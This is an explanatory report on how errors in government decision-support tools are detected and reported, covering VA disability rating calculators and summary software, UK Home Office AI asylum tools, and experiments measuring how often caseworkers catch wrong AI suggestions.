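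In November 2023 VA OIG received an allegation that the newer calculator gave wrong results, with a list of the disability combinations that caused them. VA OIG did not identify the source or say whether that person had first reported the fault within VA, so the case is not evidence that VA ignored a report. But the allegation was a good example of the second step, because it gave the auditors what they needed to reproduce the fault.

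The auditors entered those combinations, and others they chose themselves, into both calculators and compared the results with the law. The newer calculator was wrong for all the combinations in the allegation and several of the others. The older one was right in all of those cases. VA agreed that they were all errors by the newer calculator.

Most of the wrong results would have led to underpayments, ranging from $132.74 to $4,170.59 a month. The largest would have cost a veteran about $50,000 a year. One error would have led to an overpayment of $373.18 a month. The auditors picked the combinations by judgement, so their tests do not show how often the calculator was wrong.

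A VA manager confirmed that the two calculators should give the same results. VA could therefore have tested the newer one by running a large set of cases through both and investigating every difference. This would have caught every error the OIG found, though it would have missed any mistake common to both calculators.

For some combinations, such as the loss of use of both feet and one hand, the newer calculator gave no result. It displayed a message that the request had failed for an unknown reason, with instructions to try again or contact the service desk. The calculator therefore prompted raters to report a fault when it had obviously failed, but not when it returned a believable wrong amount, which was more likely to harm a veteran.

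The OIG formally notified VA of its review in February 2024. In October, 11 months after the allegation and eight after the notice, VA told raters to use only the older calculator and disabled the newer one. The auditors may have needed some of that time to confirm the errors, but they did not explain the rest. Since raters already had a working alternative, VA could have disabled the newer calculator as a precaution while it investigated.

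VA could not say what had caused the errors or how long they had been occurring. A manager in its technology office said VA had converted the calculator's rules to a new version in 2023 and no longer had the old version to compare. The conversion may have introduced the errors only months before the allegation, or they may have been there since 2017. Service desk calls about the failure message might have helped date at least some of the errors, but the OIG did not mention any records of such calls.

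This uncertainty makes it harder to find the veterans VA may have underpaid. The auditors did not try to identify them. They recommended that VA correct the errors they had found and test the calculator further, but did not recommend that it look for past underpayments. Few of the affected veterans could have spotted the mistake, since the rules are difficult even for trained raters.

### The tools for setting start dates

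VA also had two tools for working out when payments should begin. In April 2025, VA OIG (2025) found both unreliable for PACT Act claims. One was out of date but still on VA's internal page of job aids. The other, the effective date builder in the rating software, could not account for recent changes in the law.

One veteran in the audit filed a claim in March 2023 for a condition that an examiner linked to toxic exposure during military service. VA paid from the date of the claim, but should have paid from 10 August 2022, when the PACT Act became law, because the veteran already qualified on that day and filed within a year. The auditors did not say whether the rater had used the builder, but it had no function for grants of this kind.

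According to *VA Watchdog* (2025), a Military.com article on the audit, the auditors noted that claims processors had told VA about the complexities of start dates, and that VA had responded with steps such as updated training and reviews. VA had also begun to update the builder.

However, neither account describes reports of particular wrong results from the tools, which would lead an agency to respond differently than it would to general complaints. If raters complain that start dates are complicated, managers will naturally offer training, but if a rater reports that the builder gave March 2023 for a claim that should have started in August 2022, a programmer can find the missing rule.

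VA's own national quality reviews also showed a problem with start dates, which had been among the three most common types of rating error since fiscal year 2011. They accounted for 167 of 905 errors (18 per cent) in the last fiscal year before the PACT Act and 250 of 1,010 (25 per cent) in fiscal year 2023. These figures do not separate dates a tool had suggested from dates raters had worked out themselves, so VA could not tell from them whether the tools needed fixing.

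The OIG recommended that VA remove the outdated tool from the job aids page. VA instead planned to label it as historical and tell staff not to use it for decisions. Removing it would have been safer, because raters could miss the label.

VA also agreed to correct the 24 claims in which the auditors had found errors. The auditors estimated that about 31,400 of 131,000 claims had similar errors, so VA had agreed to correct fewer than one in a thousand of them. The tools did not cause all of these errors, since the OIG also blamed poor guidance and training.

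### What claims processors said in 2026

VA relies on raters to notice errors by Automated Decision Support, because they must still search the evidence even when they have the tool's summary sheet. The VA Office of Inspector General pointed this out in 2023.

Jason Anderson, the former Boise rater who called the tool "hit or miss", also told The War Horse, "I don't know that it's helped the quality." The article does not mention whether Anderson reported the tool's mistakes or only corrected them claim by claim. He left VA a year before the article appeared, so VA may have fixed some of the mistakes since then.

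VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, replied that the department had made "multiple enhancements" after the 2023 audit and that the inspector general had signed off on its progress. This was a fair response to old criticisms of the tool's accuracy, but Slaven did not say what happens when a rater finds a new mistake.

Derek Debus, the veterans' lawyer, told the same outlet that staff at the law firm check whether "the AI" has overlooked evidence. Debus cited clients who received letters incorrectly saying they had used the wrong form. People outside VA can often tell that a decision or letter is wrong, but not whether software or an employee made the mistake. When Congress took up the claim with 13 missing conditions, VA blamed the employee.

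Raters may also have little time to report errors. Employees told NOTUS in August 2026 that they must spend 80 per cent of their annual working hours actively processing cases. If they miss this target or their production target, managers can put them on an improvement plan that may end in dismissal. They said they no longer got any allowance for computer problems, training or meetings with a supervisor. If error reports are treated the same way, a rater who spends ten minutes writing one falls behind, while colleagues and future claimants benefit.

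One employee, talking about failing to meet production numbers, told NOTUS, "Everyone is afraid." It is reasonable to infer that this pressure discourages error reports, but the article contains no direct evidence that it does, and nobody in it described being punished for reporting a fault in a tool. Slaven defended VA's approach by pointing to the smaller backlog and to internal figures that show accuracy rising.

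VA calls the allowance for computer problems "excluded time". In an example from AFGE, the claims processors' union, an employee who has to complete eight claims in an eight-hour day and loses an hour to a system failure should have to complete only seven. AFGE told Congress in July 2026 that managers grant this time unevenly, whereas the employees who spoke to NOTUS said it no longer existed. Practice may differ between offices. Neither source mentions an allowance for writing error reports.

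AFGE also described "workarounds", the extra steps staff take to avoid problems created by software updates. One claims processor counted ten for a single type of claim. Each workaround shows that someone noticed a fault and found a way to finish the claim anyway. Staff who know the workaround have less reason to report the fault. New employees have to learn the workaround from colleagues or make the mistake first. VA could ask every office to list its workarounds and use the lists as error reports.

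At the same hearing, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that VA's automation and AI pilots often produced incorrect information, leaving examiners feeling more like an "unpaid software tester", FedScoop reported. If VA wants examiners to test the software, it would have to count that time as work.

Some of these speakers have an interest in the dispute. AFGE represents the employees, and VA terminated its union agreements in 2025, a decision that was still in litigation when NOTUS reported on it. Budzinski is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that oversees VA's technology. Journalists also tend to hear from unhappy staff. The accounts agree enough to make the obstacles worth investigating, but they don't establish how common the obstacles are. The speakers did not say how many error reports staff filed about Automated Decision Support or how many VA answered, and neither did VA's Becky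 Lindstrom, who described a "feedback loop" with claims processors.

A survey of randomly chosen staff would be better evidence. GAO recommended in 2015 that VA survey the people who use its main claims system and set goals for their satisfaction. VA ran a survey in January 2017 but took no steps to ensure the results were statistically valid, and it set no goals, according to Thomas. GAO later closed both recommendations. Satisfaction is also a vague measure, so it would be more useful to ask raters about the last mistake they noticed in a tool's output, whether they reported it, and whether anyone replied.

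### Why fewer reports may not mean fewer errors

If VA did publish a count of error reports, the figure would be easy to misread. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 summary sheets in a month and 50 contain an error. Raters notice 60 per cent of the errors (30) and report a fifth of those, so the office that runs the tool receives six reports.

The next month it receives three. The tool may have improved, but the same fall could have other causes.

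| | Sheets with errors | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 50 | 60% | 20% | 6 |
| The tool improves | 25 | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Staff are discouraged from reporting | 50 | 60% | 10% | 3 |
| Staff check less carefully | 50 | 30% | 20% | 3 |

Chance could also explain a fall in reports. Even if nothing had changed, an office that averages six reports a month would receive three or fewer in about one month in seven.

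A rise in reports can be just as misleading. If the agency added a button that made reporting easier, and raters then reported half the errors they noticed, the office would receive 15 reports instead of 6, even though the tool was no worse. Managers judged on the number of reports would have a reason not to add it.

The errors that raters report are also a skewed sample. Suppose that 20 of the 50 faulty sheets contain something obviously wrong, such as a reading from before the veteran was born, and 30 leave something out. If raters notice 18 of the obvious errors and 12 of the omissions, they still notice 60 per cent overall. But obvious errors make up 60 per cent of the errors they notice, compared with 40 per cent of all errors. If raters report both kinds equally often, developers who rely on the reports will give too little attention to omissions.

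An agency can calculate exactly how many reports it answered and how quickly, and it should publish these figures. They measure how it treats staff who report errors, but not what share of errors staff report. In the first month of the example, the office could answer all six reports without learning about the other 44 errors.

To estimate the missing figures, reviewers could compare a random sample of sheets with the claims files, ask the raters who used the faulty sheets whether they had noticed the error, and check whether anyone had reported it. A sample of 200 sheets would contain about ten errors, of which raters would have noticed about six and reported one. That would be enough to show that most errors go unreported, but not to track whether the tool is improving. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, reviewers would need to check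 about 900 sheets before the change and 900 after it.

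## Trials and staff surveys in UK asylum casework

Like VA's raters, UK asylum decision makers decide individual claims using long records and software that summarises them. An interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the official who decides the claim may not have conducted the interview. The UK has trials with comparison groups and a staff survey about AI, kinds of evidence that are scarce at VA.

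To decide whether someone is a refugee, an official needs the applicant's own account and information about the country the applicant fled. Under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, the official first decides whether the applicant probably has a characteristic that would cause a fear of persecution, such as a religion or political opinion, and probably does fear persecution. The official then decides whether persecution is reasonably likely if the applicant returns. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool helps officials with the applicant's account, and the Asylum Policy Search tool helps them with the Home Office's notes on the country.

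Errors are harder to define in asylum summaries than in the VA's summary sheets, where a blood pressure reading is either present or missing. If an asylum summary says that police detained an applicant but omits that they asked about a cousin's political party, two experienced officials might disagree about whether the omission matters.

The Home Office had given the policy search tool to all its asylum decision makers by July 2025 and put the summarisation tool into operation on 27 April 2026. It was also developing an assistant for writing asylum letters, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2025).

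Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o through a Microsoft cloud service. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) notes that no published government document names the model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the live tools use the same model and instructions as the versions the Home Office tested.

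### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of both tools between May and December 2024. In each pilot, a test group of decision makers used the tool and a comparison group worked without it.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June and September to October | October to December |
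| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |

Officials logged the details of their own cases. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The policy search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while officials were writing the decision. The pilots took place in different offices, so nobody measured the saving for an official who uses both tools, and it may be less than the combined 60 minutes.

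The Home Office chose the offices because they were available, and it does not report assigning officials to the groups at random. If the test groups included more experienced people, they would have been faster even without the tools. In the policy search test, both groups' cases had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, so differences in that mix do not explain the time saving. The evaluation does not make this comparison for the interview summaries.

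### What happened to the inaccurate summaries

Technical specialists, who advise decision makers and check their work, reviewed each summary for accuracy before a decision maker used it. They removed 9 per cent of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The evaluation does not report how many of the removed summaries contained invented facts, how many left something out, or how serious a fault had to be for a summary to be removed.

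Removing the bad summaries probably inflated the estimated time saving, but not by much. If the 23-minute saving covers only cases in which the official had a summary, and the faulty summaries would have saved no time, the average saving across all cases would be about 21 minutes. If each faulty summary had instead taken an official 20 extra minutes to sort out, the average would be about 19. The estimate would be further off if long or confused interviews produce the worst summaries, because those cases would have dropped out of the test group but stayed in the comparison group.

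The evaluation also leaves out the time specialists spent checking the summaries. Spending more than 23 minutes on a summary would have cancelled the whole time saving, and officials without the tool needed about 72 minutes to review a transcript. The Home Office could save this time by not checking every summary, but it has not tested that process.

The removals matter more for the findings on quality. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and recorded the results in Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system. A similar proportion passed in both groups, and none of the recorded reasons for failure concerned the tool. One would expect this if the specialists had removed the summaries most likely to mislead. The pilot tested only summaries that the specialists had approved, so it cannot show how officials would use bad summaries.

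The Home Office did not publish the sample size, but it was probably also too small to detect a moderate effect. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and about half had passed, the difference between the groups would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

### What users thought of the tools

The Home Office analysed survey answers from 26 people about the summarisation tool. Of these, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65 per cent wanted to keep using it, but only 42 per cent thought it gave them the right amount of information. Ministers and critics have both repeated the finding that 23 per cent, apparently six people, were not fully confident in the summaries.

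The summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said the missing references limited the time they saved, since they had to search the transcript for the relevant passage. Missing references also make errors harder to catch, because an official in a hurry is less likely to check a statement if finding its source takes ten minutes.

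Users of the policy search tool reported that it gave enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries. In the survey, 79 per cent were confident that its answers accurately reflected the country notes, and 5 per cent, probably two people, were not. Only 54 per cent said they would continue using it. The Home Office did not publish an error rate for this tool, so the evidence about its accuracy is mostly users' confidence.

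The evaluators also interviewed users about whether they relied on the tools too much. Nobody who had used the summaries felt that the summaries had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence, because an official who missed a fact because the summary left it out would give the same answer. Experiments in which researchers plant errors are a better test.

The Home Office was fairly open about these limits. It recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy closely early on, and fully evaluating the tools after deployment.

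### What ministers told Parliament in April 2026

Members of Parliament asked about that monitoring as the summarisation tool was about to go live. Norris (2026) replied in *Asylum* on 13 April that the Home Office had no standard operating procedure for the policy search tool but had trained caseworkers to use it. Staff also had to complete a general course called "AI for all". After the launch, the department had set up an inbox where decision makers could report problems, and its experts were still testing the tool.

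A week later, Norris answered a question about accuracy and error rates with figures from the 2024 pilots, including the 9 per cent of summaries that specialists had removed. Norris added that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had agreed the methods. This gives some assurance about the design of the pilots, but the figures for the summarisation tool were by then at least 18 months old. On 21 April, Norris said that feedback loops and "comprehensive monitoring" were in place.

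An MP also asked how the Home Office would prevent inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, a question about the difference between the pilot and live use. On 28 April, the day after the summary tool went live, Norris replied that decision makers must read all the evidence, that quality reviewers ask whether the official considered every document, and that the department was still "setting out" its approach to evaluation and feedback for the tool. Norris described no check on each summary before use. A separate question about how the department was monitoring both tools received the same reply, word for word.

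These safeguards work mainly after a bad summary has reached the official. A reviewer can confirm that an official considered the transcript without noticing that the official missed one answer on page 31. Staff can use an inbox to report only the faults they notice and have time to write up.

In another answer on 28 April, Norris referred to "two-way feedback mechanisms" but did not explain what they were, how many reports the inbox had received or what happened to those reports. This was the closest any of these answers came to promising staff a reply. Norris also described the summarisation tool as not yet operational, although the other two answers that day described it as operational.

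Tapp (2026) said in *Asylum*, another ministerial answer, that the Home Office intended to publish updated equality assessments once the summarisation tool was fully in use, but had not decided whether to publish its data protection assessments.

### The argument that the tools may be unlawful

In March 2026 Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. Its central argument is that an official who decides an asylum claim must consider everything material, and a tool that writes new text may leave some of it out. The official might then decide the claim on an incomplete or mistaken understanding of the facts, which is a ground for challenging the decision in court.

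Counsel said that language models can invent facts, give too little weight to the middle of a long text, or miss what a speaker implies. Asylum interviews are long and often conducted through an interpreter, and they may cover torture or sexuality, which applicants may mention only indirectly.

The opinion also relies on wider legal duties. A public authority must make reasonable enquiries before it acts, and counsel took this to include finding out how accurate its tools are. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment, requires a rigorous assessment before a state removes someone who may face either. Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and equality law requires the Home Office to consider whether a tool works less well for some groups.

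Counsel were most definite about secrecy, arguing that fairness entitles applicants to know that the Home Office is using AI and to see the summary, and that failing to tell them is "likely to be unlawful". Applicants are also well placed to spot mistakes in the summary. They can already obtain the transcript or recording of their interview, so showing them a two-page summary would be a small additional step.

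Most of the opinion's other conclusions are about risks, or breaches that would occur if certain facts were true. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, describes the opinion more strongly, stating that it found the tools themselves likely to be unlawful. The opinion is advice to a campaign group, based on public information, and a court with access to the Home Office's internal tests might disagree with it.

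Counsel also suspected that officials do not read the whole transcript to check the summary, because doing so should eliminate the time saving. This argument goes slightly too far, because a summary can make a long transcript quicker to read, and users in the pilot described it as a refresher. Still, a one-third reduction in the time spent on transcripts is a lot for a refresher. The Home Office could settle the question by measuring how much of the transcript officials open.

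The Home Office probably checked quality in the pilot by comparing how many decisions its reviewers upheld with and without the tool, since Calibre records quality assessments. One of counsel's criticisms seems to rest on misreading this as a comparison of how many claims ended in the same outcome. Counsel were right that neither measure shows whether a summary contained the material facts.

They suggested an index as a safer design, which would direct the official to the paragraphs where the applicant describes, for example, being tortured. An index can also miss a passage, but the official would be reading the applicant's words instead of text generated by the software.

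The Home Office's main reply is that people make the decisions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said that trained caseworkers decide claims, that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", and that the department regularly monitors them and will publish updated evaluations. The department had earlier given a similar reason for not telling applicants, saying that the summary is an extra aid and officials must still review the full transcript. This does not address counsel's concern that an official who has read the summary first may read the transcript less carefully. Counsel did not claim that software decides asylum cases.

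Alsherif and Deen reported that the department also confirmed it had not followed the principles of the government's AI Playbook, and pointed to the pilots to explain why. The pilots ended before the Playbook was published, but both full rollouts came after it.

Critics have had little success in obtaining the test results. In June 2026 the UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could withhold information about the evaluation of the pilots, because it concerned the formulation of policy and included material others had supplied in confidence. The ruling did not address whether the tools are lawful.

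### The Chief Inspector's 2026 report

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration looked at asylum casework as a whole. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) draws on 102 case files, visits to decision-making units, and a survey answered by 262 decision makers and 69 technical specialists. Inspectors gathered the evidence between June and December 2025, and the report came out in June 2026.

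Inspectors found poor quality throughout. The Home Office wants at least 75 per cent of decisions to score in the top two of five grades, but no core unit was meeting this target. Inspectors calculated that 54 per cent of decisions scored in the top two grades in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's own figure was 62 per cent, and inspectors could not reconcile the two. In a separate check of 47 decisions to grant asylum, the department's own casework team found that 37 lacked enough evidence.

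None of this is good evidence against the AI tools. The decisions in the 102 files dated from January 2024 to June 2025, before the full rollout of either tool, although a few might have come from the pilots. Tuckett attributed the poor results to pressure for output, rushed recruitment, shortened training and a two-hour limit on interviews. The share of satisfactory decisions had risen since the year to March 2024, when it was 45 per cent, but it would be equally unsafe to credit the tools with that improvement.

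Tuckett's report devoted one paragraph to AI. The policy search tool had reached every unit by July 2025, but its effectiveness and reliability "were varied". Managers blamed low awareness of the tool on the simultaneous launch of Copilot, Microsoft's general AI assistant. Staff may not use Copilot for asylum interviews or decisions, but inspectors found evidence that staff had used both it and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. An evaluation limited to the two official tools would have missed this use.

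Of the 252 decision makers who answered the survey's questions on AI, 95 had used the policy search tool, 6 the summarisation tool and 38 some other AI tool, while 142 had used none. Seventy-two agreed that the tools they had used were accurate and relevant, 21 disagreed, and 45 neither agreed nor disagreed. Fifty-five thought the tools had helped productivity, and 38 thought they had not.

These ratings are hard to use. Staff gave a single answer covering all the AI tools they had tried, so a complaint about ChatGPT counts the same as one about policy search. 110 people had used any tool, but 138 rated accuracy, so at least 28 must have rated tools they had never used. The survey closed in early August 2025, only weeks after the policy search tool had reached everyone and more than eight months before the summarisation tool went live. The published results for technical specialists, who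 would be better judges of accuracy, include no question on AI.

The inspection provides more evidence about the safeguards that ministers rely on. Norris told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence, but 84 per cent of decision makers in the survey said senior managers prioritised quantity over quality. Norris also cited the ordinary quality checks. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the technical specialists' work every two months, but some units did not do this. In units that did, only 38 per cent of the checks on decisions were satisfactory.

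Inspectors also saw interviews in which officials asked applicants to keep their answers short or did not explore important facts. The summarisation tool cannot make up for these gaps, because even a summary that matches the transcript perfectly may leave out the reason someone fled if the interviewer never asked about it.

Feedback to staff was also weak. Since moving to a new casework system, the Home Office had been unable to tell decision-making units how appeals against their decisions ended. Decision makers said feedback from technical specialists was inconsistent. Many staff also believed that managers ignored their concerns, which would give them little reason to report errors to an inbox.

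Tuckett's third recommendation was to embed and properly prioritise systems for feedback and learning lessons. Its accompanying suggestions cover appeals, refusals withdrawn before appeal, recruitment and training, but not error reports about AI tools. The Home Office accepted all three recommendations in full, according to *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published* (2026) from the Electronic Immigration Network, a website for immigration practitioners.

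### Checks on summaries in live use

Open Rights Group published the first figures from live use in October 2026, drawing on ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and information requests. Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 22 per cent failed. They examined 56 at a second stage, and 30 of those failed, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026).

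The failure rate depends on how the experts chose the 56 summaries for the second stage, and the Home Office has not explained this. If they were rechecking doubtful summaries from the first stage, the 30 failures are about 15 per cent of the original 203, which is how Open Rights Group counted them. If the 56 were a new random sample, the failure rate was 54 per cent.

Even 15 per cent is higher than the pilot's 9 per cent. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first-stage rate is about 17 to 28 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence for a rise is weaker at 15 per cent, because the lower end of the interval is then about 11 per cent. The experts may also have marked more strictly than the specialists did in 2024, and the Home Office has not published the marking form.

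Open Rights Group objected that the experts had checked only 0.3 per cent of an estimated 70,000 cases. The estimate looks high, since only about 62,000 cases were waiting for a first decision in September 2025. The share also matters less than the group implied, because a random sample of 203 summaries gives a similar margin of error whether it comes from 20,000 or 70,000. But 203 summaries are too few to show whether the tool does worse with particular nationalities or kinds of claim. Checking a sample also does not help applicants whose summaries nobody checked, whereas in the pilot specialists reviewed every summary.

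The group also questioned whether the tools save time. It calculated that the Home Office had made 42 per cent fewer initial decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29 per cent. These figures make it hard to claim that the tools have transformed productivity, but they don't show that the tools slowed anyone down, because staffing, the mix of cases and ministers' priorities also affect output. In the year or so to May 2025, for instance, 42 per cent of decision makers left.

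A faulty summary does not necessarily lead to a wrong decision. Suppose that 22 per cent of summaries are faulty and officials notice four-fifths of the faults. They would then decide about 4 per cent of claims without noticing that the summary was wrong, and only some of those faults would affect the outcome. The Home Office could test these assumptions, starting with the 45 or so summaries that failed the first stage. For each one, a reviewer could compare the decision with the transcript and ask the official whether the fault had been obvious.

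The policy search tool would be easier to audit, because the Home Office logs every question staff enter. Experts could draw a random sample of questions and compare the answers with the country notes. Norris told Parliament in April that expert testing of this tool was continuing, but by August a new minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

An independent inspection could examine both tools. According to Bot Mutiny, a campaigner at Open Rights Group told WIRED in October that the Chief Inspector's office had asked for more information while planning next year's inspections. The office said it knew of the concerns but does not confirm topics before publishing its plan.

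## Experiments on whether officials catch a tool's errors

Experiments can measure how often officials notice a wrong output, because the researchers know in advance which outputs are wrong. Neither the audit by VA's auditors nor the later review of overrides could measure this, although the auditors did find a decision that apparently rested on an incomplete summary sheet.

### Two rates that determine whether review helps

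The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that officials correct. The wrong-change rate is the share of right outputs that they replace with something wrong.

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. Reviewers fix 30 of the errors (60 per cent) and leave 20, but they also wrongly change 38 of the 950 correct outputs (4 per cent). The total number of errors rises from 50 to 58, even though the reviewers fixed most of the tool's errors.

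Review made things worse because there were 19 right outputs for every wrong one. At that ratio, review reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than 19 times the wrong-change rate. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of errors can wrongly change no more than about 3.2 per cent of right outputs before they add more errors than they fix. With a worse tool that made 200 errors in 1,000 outputs, the same reviewers would fix 120 and add 32, leaving 112. Reviewers who reduce errors can therefore start to increase them as an agency improves its tool.

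An error count gives every error the same weight. If the 30 errors that reviewers fixed were wrongful refusals of asylum and the 38 they added were minor mistakes in letters, the review was well worth doing.

Automation bias lowers the catch rate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, raises the wrong-change rate because people ignore a tool's advice even when it is good. Training staff to be more suspicious of a tool could therefore raise both the catch rate and the wrong-change rate.

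### Food-assistance caseworkers and a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both rates in benefits work. In mid-2025 the researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food-assistance programme, but do not decide claims.

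Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. The questions were hard because the researchers modelled them on mistakes that government reviewers find in real cases. Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions with language models, had experts check them, and then varied how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

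Caseworkers without suggestions got 49 per cent of the questions right, and those with suggestions averaged 70 per cent. To isolate the effect of errors, the researchers looked at the 35 questions for which they had a plausible wrong suggestion.

| Questions | Right answers with no suggestion | After a right suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
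| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

The catch rate was therefore 18.5 per cent, slightly below the 20 to 25 per cent expected from guessing. On the easy questions, the chatbot misled many caseworkers who would have answered correctly on their own, though four questions are too few to estimate the size of this effect reliably. Caseworkers also answered wrongly after 27 per cent of the correct suggestions, which is the equivalent of the wrong-change rate.

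At these rates, giving caseworkers the chatbot would improve their answers to these 35 questions as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Their answers would be better than the chatbot's own only if it was wrong about 60 per cent of the time or more. Both calculations assume that the two rates stay the same whatever the chatbot's accuracy. That seems reasonable, because caseworkers with good chatbots did not follow them significantly more often than caseworkers with bad ones, and caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy.

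Gosciak and colleagues consider it a much larger problem when caseworkers don't follow good advice than when they follow bad advice. They call the first problem the "AI underreliance plateau", because caseworkers' accuracy stopped keeping pace with the chatbot's once the chatbot was right about 80 per cent of the time. The figures support their view. With a chatbot that was right 85 per cent of the time, 100 questions like these would produce about 23 wrong answers where its suggestion was right and 12 where it was wrong. But the 12 may matter more to an agency that decides claims, because everyone who uses the tool may make the same mistake.

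The 18.5 per cent figure is probably too low for an adjudicator who can check the source. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so a caseworker who doubted a suggestion could check it only against memory. They also chose the most plausible wrong suggestions. The trial therefore tested whether people who half-remember a rule will trust their memory over a confidently worded suggestion, which is a different task from checking a summary against a file.

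### Unemployment adjudicators in Colorado

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, studied eight adjudicators who decide claims at Colorado's unemployment insurance agency. The adjudicators tried a language model that drafts follow-up questions for a claimant or employer, such as why someone quit. They worked on 200 past claims, with the tool one week and without it the next, and produced 788 sets of questions. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared pairs of question sets without knowing who or what had written them.

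The tool made no measurable difference to average quality, and it saved four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All eight adjudicators still called it useful, and half thought it saved time. An agency that relied on a staff survey would probably have bought the tool.

Adjudicators sent the tool's draft unchanged 22 per cent of the time and discarded it 1 per cent of the time. In 202 comparisons, reviewers clearly preferred the drafts adjudicators had worked on to the tool's own, so human review improved the output here. Magesh and colleagues conclude there was no evidence of over-reliance. But they planted no errors, and an adjudicator who sent a draft unchanged may have found nothing wrong with it or may have barely read it.

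The trial also shows how easily a study can overstate a tool's benefit. Reviewers compared the questions adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial with those the agency had originally sent, and preferred the trial questions by 56 per cent to 26. The participants may have been better than average, or they may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew that someone would grade their work. If the researchers had compared the tool only with past work, they would have credited it with an improvement that adjudicators achieved without it.

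### Child-protection staff who saw faulty scores

A fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test whether staff catch a tool's errors, which they could not have done on purpose. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and staff could decline to investigate these only with a supervisor's approval. The county later found that the fault had fed wrong data into some of the scores.

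De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory, compared with 57 per cent of those that should not have had the label. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the rest.

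Staff were clearly using more than the score. But the 57 per cent does not measure how often they caught the tool's errors, because the corrected score is also only a prediction. A family labelled by mistake may still have needed a visit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did fairly well because they could hear the caller's account, could open the original records, where the data were correct, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Staff who start after a tool arrives may never learn to judge cases without it, so an agency cannot assume that they will do as well.

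A year later, Green (2021) was much more pessimistic in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight and argued that most research shows people cannot do what these policies require of them. In Green's view, the policies make things worse because they give agencies a false sense of security and shift the blame for a bad tool onto junior staff. Green proposed that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works and win approval after public review.

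Later research suggests that the first of these claims is too broad. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial on 4,681 reports to a US county's child-protection agency. For a random set of families, the teams deciding whether to investigate could consult a risk score based on past records. The children in those families later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the agency investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search for a family's history and could think about what had changed.

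Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have. This estimate is less certain than the hospital result because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a trial in which the algorithm decided alone. The setting also favoured the teams, since about five people discussed each case and had information the algorithm lacked, whereas a VA rater normally works alone from much the same records as the software.

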